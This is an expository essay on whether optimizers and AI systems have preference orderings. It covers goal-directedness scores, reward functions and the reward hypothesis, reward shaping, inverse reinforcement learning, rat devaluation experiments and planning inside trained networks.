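A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling the utilities shouldn't affect the score, and it doesn't, because β halves. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give it a negative score instead.

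In a larger grid with a cliff beside the goal, a system's score for reaching the goal fell as the share of random moves increased. The score also fell when the goal was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

Orseau and colleagues compare an agent with a device, but this score compares the mouse with random movement. A toy car wired to turn towards the smell of cheese would therefore also score 0.69. A stone scores 0 only because we assume it had no alternative. If we wrongly listed "up" and "down" as its options, it would get the maximum score for preferring to be low.

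### Is there a fact to measure?

By 2025 these problems had led some philosophers to doubt the whole project. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

One of their objections concerns a mouse in a grid without any cheese. The mouse can't do better or worse at getting cheese, so it scores 0 whether it is searching for cheese or wandering about. But this seems right if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it should be understood, because behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

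Their objection about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. We could separate some of these goals by offering it different foods, but we will always leave some finer distinctions untested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure treats the rest of the world as unresponsive to the agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

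Researchers have tried to get around some of these limits. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and others to first estimate what a system can do, then measure how far it uses those abilities for a given task. This would distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't find it. Xu and Rivera propose looking for signs of goals inside a trained network instead of in its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the question of how finely to describe goals comes up there too.

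Every one of these measures depends on choices the observer makes, but it doesn't follow that the results are arbitrary. Once we have fixed the options, the variables and the alternatives to compare, it is a matter of fact whether a goal predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a guess does, and we can be wrong about it.

### What consistency is evidence of

We can treat consistency the same way, by asking what else would have produced it. Suppose Bea takes a test with 25 budgets, like the one in the Netherlands, and beforehand we think it equally likely that she compares bundles carefully, splits her money in half, or chooses at random. She would pass if she compared carefully or split her money in half, but almost never if she chose at random. If Bea passes, we can practically rule out that she chose at random, but the other two remain equally likely, at about one half each.

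We usually have other reasons to think that people evaluate their options, such as what they say and what they regret. If their choices also pass a demanding test of consistency, that is good evidence that their evaluations form a stable ranking. With a slime mould or a machine, we may have no other reason to think that it evaluates anything. Consistent choices then show that its behaviour fits an ordering and isn't random, but they are as likely if it follows a rule that happens to produce an order as if it evaluates its options. With a crowd of buyers, consistency in their total purchases doesn't even show that any individual's choices fit an ordering.

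More choices of the same kind won't show whether a system is evaluating its options or following a rule. We learn more from a change that an evaluator and a rule-follower would respond to differently, such as the neighbour's gift to Bea or moving the mouse's cheese. Even if Bea responds as someone carefully comparing her options would, she could still be following a more complicated rule.

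## Does a utility or reward function give an optimizer a preference ordering?

Bea never told anyone what she was maximising, so we had to infer it from her purchases. Engineers often write a machine's utility or reward function themselves, but that function may not describe the machine's preferences. People use "its preferences" for at least four different things, and in a trained machine these may not match.

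### Four candidates

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who gives a learner rewards so that it will pursue a task she has in mind. Suppose the learner is a robot that takes tea around an office. From the kitchen it can go left, to one person waiting just outside the door, or right, down a corridor to a room with two people waiting. Alice gives it a reward of 1 for every cup it delivers. The robot gets 1 immediately if it goes left, or 0 for the walk down the corridor and then 2 if it goes right.

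To compare the routes, we add up the rewards and count later ones for less. If the rewards at successive steps are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, the *return* is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With a discount factor of 0.9, going left has a return of 1 and going right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. When chance affects what happens, we compare policies by their expected return.

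Suppose the robot stores this reward function, correctly predicts where each route leads, calculates both returns and takes the route with the higher one. Suppose also that Alice wants exactly what the function rewards. Then the right route ranks above the left in Alice's plans, in the rewards, in the robot's calculations and in its behaviour. For an ideal maximiser like this, it doesn't matter which of these rankings we call its preferences.

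When a robot learns by trial and error, what its designer Alice wants may differ from what she rewards. Abel and colleagues point out that a designer may know far more about the task than the learner can perceive. Alice may want the tea to arrive hot, yet reward every cup equally because the robot can count cups but not measure their temperature. She may also reward things she doesn't care about, such as each metre the robot travels down the corridor, because this helps it learn the route sooner. So her *specification*, meaning the task she has in mind, is one candidate for the robot's preferences, and the *training signal*, meaning the rewards it actually gets, is another.

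Many learning systems also store *value estimates*, which are forecasts of the return from each action. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both routes, and after each trip moves its estimate for that route halfway towards the return it got. It happens to try left first, so its estimate for left rises to 0.5 while its estimate for right stays at 0. If it always takes the route with the higher estimate, it will go left every morning and never discover that right gives a return of 1.8. Its estimates will therefore keep ranking left above right, the reverse of the training signal's ranking.

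Engineers avoid this trap by making the robot choose at random on, say, one trip in ten. Its behaviour then sometimes departs from its estimates, so the ranking read off its behaviour is another candidate for its preference ordering. Some systems have no value estimates. Engineers can adjust a policy directly by making actions more likely when they have led to high returns. The robot can then come to go right reliably without storing a number for either route.

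Engineers also usually stop giving rewards once training ends. If Alice then rewrites the reward function but doesn't retrain the robot, the robot will behave as before. The new function reflects what Alice wants, but we can't use it to predict what the robot will do.

### Which rankings can a reward function express?

A reward function gives a complete and transitive ranking of policies, because each policy has an expected return and any two returns are either equal or one is higher. It is harder to say whether every ranking comes from some reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

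If a goal is just one policy for the system to follow, the hypothesis is trivially true, since we can reward exactly the actions that the policy takes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, instead require the reward function to rank all policies as the designer would, because training in a complicated world rarely finds the best one. If Alice's robot ends up with an imperfect policy, it matters to her which imperfect policies the rewards favour.

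Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function with discounting fits such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five axioms. Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. With those four alone, we could define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before the step. Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

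The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes Markov rewards possible. It restricts how a comparison between two histories can change when we add the same step to the start of both. Suppose Alice ranks delivering two cups above delivering one. If the robot has to recharge first in both cases, she must still rank two cups above one, by γ times as much as before.

We can state "by γ times as much" without assuming any utilities, because Alice also ranks gambles. For example, if she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. When γ is 1, the axiom means that, given an even chance of two histories, she doesn't mind which one a delay would come before, even if she likes one much more. Bowling and colleagues show that fixing γ at 1 amounts to the axiom from which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived a plain sum of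 rewards. The discount can also vary from step to step.

Some ordinary tasks violate these axioms. Suppose the robot visits the library and then the studio, and Alice wants it to serve tea in one and coffee in the other, but doesn't mind which drink goes where. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for tea and coffee in the library, and *c* and *d* the discounted rewards for tea and coffee in the studio. Alice needs *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* each to be higher than both *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. This is impossible, because each pair of totals adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Abel and colleagues give an example of the same form, and another in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

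Alice can solve the problem by redescribing the robot's situation. If "in the studio after serving tea" and "in the studio after serving coffee" are different situations, she can reward coffee in one and tea in the other. Whether a reward function can express her task therefore depends on how finely she describes the situations it applies to. This is the same issue of individuating options as in the example of the polite guest's last apple.

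Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a further 0 or 1. Suppose Alice scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, so the score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, so the score is 1. This better policy requires remembering the first reward, and no Markov reward makes it best unless the description of the situation includes what that first reward was.

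Redescription doesn't help when the ranking violates independence. Suppose Alice wants the robot to deliver as many cups as possible, as long as it spills no more than one a day on average.

| Daily plan | Cups delivered | Cups spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 1 |
| Fast | 20 | 2 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |

She ranks careful above fast, because fast breaks her limit. But suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and follows the slow plan if it lands heads. If it is careful on the other days, it delivers 7.5 cups a day on average. If it is fast on the other days, it delivers 12.5 and spills exactly one, which is within her limit, so she ranks the mix with fast above the mix with careful. No utility function's expected value gives both rankings, so no reward function can either. Bowling and colleagues use a case like this to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

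Skalse and Abate prove a related result about designers who care about several rewards at once. A single Markov reward can match such a designer's ranking of policies only if it is a weighted sum of the separate rewards, with fixed weights. This rules out, for example, ranking policies by whichever reward they do worst on, or using one reward only to break ties in another. A Markov reward also usually can't express instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as that it should always be able to get back to where it started, because two robots may take the same steps although only one could have turned back.

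Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial worlds, most with four situations and three actions, and checked whether some reward function made exactly those policies best. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. As with Afriat's method, a computer can quickly construct a suitable function or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

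### One ranking, many reward functions

Even when a reward function fits a ranking, other reward functions fit it too. Suppose Alice changes the rewards on the right-hand route from 0 and 2 to 4.5 and −3. The return is 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, the same as before. Going left still has a return of 1, so the ranking of the two routes hasn't changed.

We can't treat the reward for a single step as a liking. If we did, we would have to conclude that the robot was indifferent to the corridor and liked delivering tea before the change, and that it now enjoys walking down the corridor and hates delivering tea. Yet a robot that maximises its return behaves the same way in both cases.

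Engineers know this technique as *potential-based reward shaping*, which Abel and colleagues credit to Andrew Ng and others. It assigns a number Φ, the *potential*, to each situation. To the reward for each step, we then add

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

Alice's new rewards come from giving the corridor a potential of 5 and everywhere else 0. Entering the corridor adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving it subtracts 5, which turns 2 into −3. The robot leaves one step later, so the subtraction is discounted to 0.9 × 5 and the changes cancel. Any other potential for the corridor would cancel too. For example, with −5 the rewards are −4.5 and 7, and the return is again 1.8.

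Reshaping also changes value estimates. In the corridor, the robot's remaining return is 2 under the original rewards and −3 under the new ones, so a perfectly accurate estimate changes sign even though the robot's behaviour stays the same. But reshaping subtracts the same potential from the value of every action available in a given situation, so the differences between those values don't change. In the kitchen, right is still worth 0.8 more than left. To learn how a robot ranks its options from its estimates, we should look at these differences.

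This is consistent with the proofs by Bowling and colleagues, and by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, that the reward function for a given ranking is unique except for its scale, because their rankings cover histories of every length, including unfinished ones. Under the original rewards, a history that stops in the corridor has a return of 0, which is lower than the return from going left. Under the new ones, its return is 4.5, which is higher. So the two functions give the same ranking of finished trips, but different rankings once unfinished trips are included.

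Alice could tell us which function matches her own ranking of unfinished trips, but we couldn't learn this from the robot's behaviour if every trip runs to the end. Similarly, Maurice never has to choose between his two ways of staying at home.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues compare it with revealed preference theory in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and explain why knowing the policy isn't enough. To work out how investors would respond to a new tax on trading, an economist needs to know what they are trying to achieve, not only how they trade today.

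Researchers who infer a reward function from behaviour face the same problem as economists who infer a ranking from purchases, which is that more than one answer fits the data. A reward of 0 for everything fits any behaviour, just as a ranking that ties everything fits any purchases. Even if we exclude that function, reshaping a reward that fits gives infinitely many others that fit equally well. Researchers have devised rules for picking one, but Rolland and colleagues point out that none of these rules guarantees that it is the true one.

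We could find out which of the two reward functions the robot has by watching a second robot with the same function but a discount factor of 0.4. Watching the first robot repeat its trip wouldn't help. Under Alice's original rewards, going right is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the second robot, so it goes left. Under the reshaped rewards, going right is worth 4.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.3, so it goes right.

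Rolland and colleagues generalise this idea. If two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently, their behaviour can determine the function up to the addition of a constant. The researchers give a condition for when two agents are enough. No number of agents is enough if some part of the situation changes in a way that depends only on its own past, as the weather does. The method also assumes that the agents share a reward function, which we can't learn from watching them.

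All of this assumes that the agents are good at maximising. If we drop that assumption, behaviour tells us much less. Here are three accounts of a robot that goes right:

| Value it puts on left and right | How it chooses | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.8 | Takes the highest | Right |
| −1 and −1.8 | Takes the lowest | Right |
| None | Follows the rule "go right" | Right |

On the first account, the robot has a goal and is perfectly rational, while on the second it has the opposite goal and is perfectly *irrational*, always doing what is worst by its own standard. We could distinguish the rule from these two accounts by blocking the right-hand corridor or moving the people who want tea, but no experiment on the robot's behaviour could distinguish the two accounts from each other. Reversing the signs of a set of numbers turns the highest into the lowest, so both accounts predict the same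 behaviour in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we can't rule out the perverse account by preferring simpler explanations. The perverse account is hardly any longer, since it only adds a minus sign to the goal and replaces "highest" with "lowest". The rule "go right" may be shorter than either. So even if we prefer simple explanations, behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent wants or how rational it is. This is like the circle of belief and preference, where we could infer either one only by assuming the other. Oesterheld's method for assigning utility functions to physical structures avoids the problem by assuming that the designer is roughly rational.

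We make a similar assumption about people and rarely notice it. When someone groans after missing a train, we infer that they wanted to catch it. But the groan is also behaviour, and it is evidence of what they wanted only because we assume that people groan when they fail and not when they succeed.

For a machine whose code we can read, the perverse account may not be a real alternative. Some engineers write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. Such a program might assign costs of −1 and −1.8 to the two routes and take the one with the lower cost. Nobody would say that it wants to withhold tea and keeps failing, because the engineers have only chosen a different sign. A behaviourist can treat the difference between the first two accounts of the robot in the same way. A mentalist who thinks that the difference would be real in a person has to say what it consists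 of, other than a difference in what the person would choose.

### Choosing at random

Once training is over, the robot has a settled route each morning, but many systems draw their actions at random. Suppose an assistant program gives tea a score of 1 and coffee a score of 0, and recommends each drink with a probability proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the *temperature*. It recommends tea 73 per cent of the time when *T* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *T* is 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, the probability that it recommends tea approaches 100 per cent.

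We can still rank the options by how often the program recommends them. The temperature doesn't affect this order. But we can't work out from the frequencies how much better tea scores than coffee unless we know the temperature, because doubling both the scores and the temperature leaves every probability the same.

As with the coin toss between tea and coffee, no ordinary reward function makes such a mixture the only best policy. Rolland and colleagues instead assume that an agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions. Such an agent does best by mixing its actions, taking those with a higher value more often.

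Other random choosers have no ranking to find. Suppose a program picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each 60 per cent of the time. If each drink had a fixed score, tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than water, and water higher than tea. That is impossible, so recording more of the program's choices wouldn't reveal a ranking.

### Several utilities at once

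A system can also lack a complete ranking because it uses more than one standard. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express a goal that makes some outcomes incomparable, since any two numbers can be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study agents that have several utility functions and no fixed way of combining them.

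Under one of their rules, the agent picks every option that is best by at least one of its utilities. A and B in the table come from one of their examples, and C is added here.

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| B | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| C | 9.30 | 2.90 |

Offered A and B, the agent picks both, because each is best by one utility. Offered B and C, it picks only B, which is better by both. If picking both A and B meant they were tied, A would also have to rank above C. But offered A and C, the agent picks both, so no complete ranking fits these choices. They satisfy Sen's condition alpha but violate beta, because the agent picks both A and C from the pair but only A and B from all three.

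In practice, an agent usually has to choose one option. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person in this position, who gives weight *w* to the first utility and 1 − *w* to the second, where *w* varies a little between occasions. She chooses B over A only when *w* is above about 0.94, so if her weight varies around that figure, she sometimes picks A and sometimes B. They prove that an observer who assumes she has a single utility function will take her to be imperfectly rational, although she never picks an option that is worse on both utilities.

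We can sometimes tell her apart from someone who has one utility function and makes random errors. If each of them picks A over B half the time, their choices between A and B can't distinguish them, however many we observe, but their choices involving a third option, C, can. For the person with one utility function, if the errors are equally large for every pair, A and B must have the same utility, so they should beat C equally often. The person with two utilities always picks B over C, but she picks C over A whenever *w* is above about 0.97.

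To train language models, companies ask people to compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts these judgements with a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The training signal is therefore a ranking read off choices made by people rather than by the language model. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this procedure is flawed from the start, because people usually have to pick one answer even when they find the two incomparable, for example when one is kinder and the other more accurate. The reward model still gives each answer a single number, so it ranks one above the other or ties them.

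The objection is strongest for pairs that involve such a trade-off. When one answer is both kinder and more accurate, making people choose loses no information. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people pick both options and then estimating several utilities from their answers. They tried this on 100 simulated choices and recovered both utilities that had produced them, up to changes that preserve the order. But the simulated person followed exactly the rule their method assumes, so we don't yet know how well it would work with real people.

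A machine that inherits several utilities from people still has to do something when those utilities conflict. Its designers might have it toss a coin, use a default or hand the decision to a person. If the default is A, the machine will choose A over B every time, and someone who sees only those choices will conclude that it ranks A higher.

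## Does an optimizer evaluate its options or only follow a choice rule?

A machine that always picks A over B may compare the two first, or it may only contain the instruction "pick A". That instruction is a *choice rule*, a procedure that determines which option a system selects, whether or not the system evaluates anything. As with Bea, we can't tell from the picks alone which kind of machine we have, but we can build simple machines of each kind and see when they behave differently.

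### Three machines at a junction

Suppose three robot mice each stand at a junction with cheese on the left and water on the right. Cheese is worth 3 and water is worth 1, and all three turn left.

- The *table* contains one line for this junction, "turn left".
- The *learner* stores a number for each turn, 3 for left and 1 for right, and takes the turn with the higher number. After each trip, it moves the number for that turn halfway towards what it got.
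- The *planner* stores a map of what lies at the end of each path and, separately, a score for each thing it might find there. It predicts that left leads to cheese and right leads to water, looks up the scores 3 and 1, and turns left.

Suppose cheese becomes worthless. We set the planner's score for cheese to 0, and from then on the learner gets 0 when it reaches the cheese. The learner's table has no score for cheese that we could change.

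| Visit after the change | Table | Learner (its numbers for left and right) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | Left (3 and 1) | Right |
| Second | Left | Left (1.5 and 1) | Right |
| Third | Left | Right (0.75 and 1) | Right |

The planner turns right at once, without trying the worthless cheese. The learner has to turn left twice and get nothing before its number for left drops below 1. The table will always turn left.

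We get a different result if cheese keeps its worth and we swap the two bowls. If the planner has a camera and updates its map, it turns right on the next visit. The learner turns left and finds water, which is worth 1. Its number for left falls from 3 to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1 without dropping below it. So the learner keeps turning left, like the tea robot that never tried the corridor. A camera wouldn't help, because the learner has nowhere to store what is in the bowls.

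The planner assigns its 3 to cheese, so the value applies wherever the cheese is, while the learner assigns its 3 to turning left, which combines what is on the left with how much that is worth. Researchers call systems like the planner *model-based*, because they use a model of where each action leads, and systems like the learner *model-free*.

The planner switched immediately only because we changed its score. If the cheese had gone bad and nobody had updated the score, the planner would have turned left too. Psychologists can't edit a score inside an animal, so they have to make its food worthless in some other way.

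### Devaluing a rat's food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The experimenters then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever without giving them any food.

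In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. Both groups had learned to dislike something they used to eat, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The rats couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because it produced nothing. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad, which the planner can do but the learner and the table can't.

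Psychologists call this an *outcome devaluation* test. A common version uses two actions that earn different foods. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats could eat one of the foods freely for an hour, which presumably filled them up, and then spent ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. The researchers then repeated the test with the other food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that rats in a similar test pressed less on the lever for the food they had just filled up on, whatever drug treatment they had received earlier. Tiredness would not explain why they pressed one lever less than the other when both were available.

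Rats don't always behave like the planner, though. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals. Some then received lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and afterwards ate far fewer of the sucrose pellets they had worked for. When tested without rewards, they still pressed as much as rats without the aversion. They also pressed the correct lever for each signal, so they hadn't forgotten the task. They pressed less than the others only when pressing earned pellets again.

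The learner would do the same, since it changes only after its own actions have had bad results. Many researchers therefore treat habits as model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently questioned this view and explained habits by repetition instead. A habit would then be more like a line in the table that gets stronger each time the animal follows it. The same action can also come from planning and habit together, so even for a single press we may not be able to say which of the three machines a rat resembles.

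Psychologists have also disagreed about how illness changes what a food is worth to a rat. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, compare two explanations: the food becomes a sign of coming illness, or the rat has to taste the food again and find it unpleasant, which they call *incentive learning*. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson had let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill once. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. But Rescorla found that rats could respond less without tasting the food again.

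Balleine and colleagues suspected that the position of the action mattered. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session in which this earned sucrose, they gave half the rats lithium chloride immediately and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the final action less than the others but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but did not affect the final one.

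The first action fits a planner that revises its score for a food only by tasting it. The final action seems to depend on a more automatic reaction to being close to the food. Until it had tasted the sucrose again, a rat would work towards it as readily as ever but hold back at the last step. Whether we say this rat preferred getting the sucrose to going without depends on which action we look at.

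### Plans inside trained networks

We know the planner compares outcomes because we built it to. Engineers who train a neural network don't write the computations it performs, so they have to look for such comparisons after training.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Players have to think ahead because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned through model-free training, without being given a model of the game. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

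They used *linear probes*, simple programs that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to look for plans. For each square, a probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a game, the predictions became more accurate over those steps.

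A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the player to walk and 200 for pushing a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its internal activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use, and the long route as the way to start. Depending on which layer they altered, the player walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random changes of a similar size, the player walked the long way in 28 to 34 per cent of levels and pushed the box the long way in 4 to 32 per cent.

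This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it is mainly examples of the network dropping a blocked or roundabout route and finding another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Sokoban network does this. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can emerge.

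Erasing a blocked route only requires checking whether the route works, whereas the planner at the junction compares two routes that both work. The Sokoban network does usually choose the shorter of two workable routes, but it might not need to score them to do so, because a search that spreads outwards at an even speed reaches the end of the shorter route first.

The network probably couldn't pass a devaluation test either. It changes its plans when walls appear or disappear, as the planner does when we swap the bowls. But if we decided after training that one target was worthless, nothing on the board would show this, and the network no longer receives rewards. We would have to retrain it or alter its internal numbers.

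Even retraining may not replace what a system has learned to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on one goal and then on another. They still valued features of the first goal, even when those features had no part in the second. Their choices between objects in unfamiliar settings were also coherent. So a trained agent can have an orderly ranking that we couldn't work out from its current reward function. But stored values like the learner's could also produce such a ranking, so its coherence isn't evidence of planning.

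Knowing that a network looks ahead isn't enough to predict what it will do. Erik Jenner and others showed in 2024 that the chess network Leela represents future moves when it solves certain puzzles, and that these representations affect the move it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong, even though it favours the right later moves once someone has played the earlier ones for it. The paper's explanation is that expectations about good moves, learned in training, can override look-ahead. A person who did this might say that she saw the winning move but played her usual one out of habit.

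### Which machines have a ranking?

Under Hausman's 2024 definition, an agent has a preference only if it ranks its options, as it understands them, and that ranking influences what it chooses. Hausman and Guala also hold that the same preference leads to different choices when the agent's beliefs change. We can check the three machines against these conditions.

The table doesn't contain a ranking. If it had a line for every possible menu of cheese, water and bread, an observer might find a ranking that fit all the machine's choices. But the machine would still use only the line for the current menu. If we changed one line, the others would stay the same, because no ranking inside the machine produced them.

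The learner compares its number for turning left, which is 3, with its number for turning right. If we raised the number for right above 3, it would turn right. So it has a ranking that causes its choices, but it ranks turns rather than cheese and water. The 3 might be a preference for turning left or a belief that turning left brings 3 units of reward. If it is a belief, the learner's only preference is for more reward, and that preference consists in its rule of choosing the turn with the higher number.

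The planner stores its beliefs in a map and its preferences in separate scores. We can change its choice by changing either one alone. If the map wrongly shows cheese on the left, the planner turns left, much as Tony goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he wrongly thinks his favourite restaurant is closed.

Dietrich and List use Peter Wakker's distinction between models of decision-making that only get the choices right and models that also match the process behind them. The description "It compares cheese with water and takes the better one" gets all three machines' choices right before we change anything, but it matches the process only in the planner.

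A functionalist would therefore probably say that the planner has both beliefs and preferences, because its map represents the world and its scores move it to act. For her, it doesn't matter that the planner is made of silicon. She has more reason to hesitate over the learner, because a single number both represents the world and moves it to act. She has no reason to attribute preferences to the table.

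Guala would give a similar verdict without examining the optimizer's internal workings. He says that mice and crabs genuinely have preferences, because their behaviour changes systematically when we vary their incentives, and we can find the point at which they are indifferent. Mice that have to work for different kinds of water show a regular demand curve, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one.

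We can do the same with the machines by charging them for turning left. If the charge is *c*, the planner compares 3 − *c* with 1 and turns right once *c* is above 2. The learner's number for left moves towards 3 − *c*, so the learner also ends up turning right if *c* is above 2, though this may take several visits. With a charge of 2.5, for example, its number falls from 3 to 1.75, then to 1.125, then to about 0.81. Both machines are indifferent at the same charge, but the learner takes longer to respond. The table turns left however large the charge is.

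Guala says that a cocaine habit that doesn't respond to cost at all falls outside the theory of choice, and the table seems to fall outside it too. Yet he says that Tony has a preference even when Tony refuses pepperoni pizza purely out of habit. These claims are consistent if Tony's habit does respond to cost. He may refuse without thinking at the usual price, but presumably he would reconsider if someone paid him enough to eat it.

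Hausman's position is less clear. He accepts that a mentalist view limits preferences to agents with the necessary mental capacities. Since he grants Guala's point about other animals and robots, he concludes that his mentalism is a view only of *human* preferences and is less general than a view that identifies preferences with choices. So the mentalist part of his account doesn't cover the planner, but he doesn't deny that the planner has preferences.

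This fits awkwardly with Hausman's argument against Thoma that a disposition to choose is mental if it depends on belief. If the planner's map counts as a set of beliefs, then by the same argument the planner's disposition to turn left is a mentalist preference, and the account would cover some robots after all. To avoid this, Hausman would have to say that the map isn't a set of beliefs, or that depending on belief makes a disposition mental only in humans. He would then need a reason for treating humans differently.

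### Does evaluation require feeling or a stake?

One possible reason to deny that the planner evaluates its options is that nothing matters to it. It isn't hungry, and reaching the cheese does it no good. If we had entered different scores, it would have gone for the water just as readily. Some philosophers think you can evaluate one thing as better than another only if it matters to you which one you get. If so, the planner only compares numbers, and any evaluating was done by whoever chose them.

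Views differ on what it takes for something to matter. It may require feeling, such as enjoying the cheese or being disappointed by its absence. *Enactivists*, who explain the mind through the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, look instead at what a creature needs to survive. An animal has a stake in finding food because it will die without it, so food is good for the animal whether or not anyone has given food a score.

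To illustrate the planner's lack of feeling, we can subtract 5 from both its scores. Cheese now scores −2 and water −4, and the planner still turns left. For a person, choosing the better of two treats is very different from choosing the milder of two punishments, and a ranking doesn't capture this difference.

A functionalist can reply that the difference shows up once we add an option. Suppose the planner can also stay where it is, and we score staying at 0. With the original scores it still goes for the cheese, but with the new ones it stays put. People approach treats eagerly, put off punishments, and learn different things from each. The functionalist can say that the planner lacks this wider pattern of behaviour, and that a machine with enough of it would be treating some options as good and others as bad. Someone who thinks feeling is essential will answer that such a machine would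 only be *acting* as if the options were good or bad.

The rat experiments provide some evidence that feeling plays a part in evaluation. On the incentive learning account, a rat learns that sucrose has become worse by tasting it and having an unpleasant reaction. If that reaction is a feeling, then feeling is part of how rats come to value foods. But we could also build a planner that lowers its score for a food only when its sensor touches the food and detects something harmful. Like the rats, the planner would have to come into contact with the food again before it changed its route. So the experiments may show that feeling has this role in rats, but they don't show that only a feeling could have it.

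People also seem to have preferences without any feeling. A patient can rank a morning at the dentist above an afternoon there without emotion. And people care about things in which they have no personal stake. In an example of Hausman's, Abigail prefers that one party win control of the Senate, although she rightly believes the result won't affect her interests. Someone about to die can still prefer that her money go to one charity rather than another.

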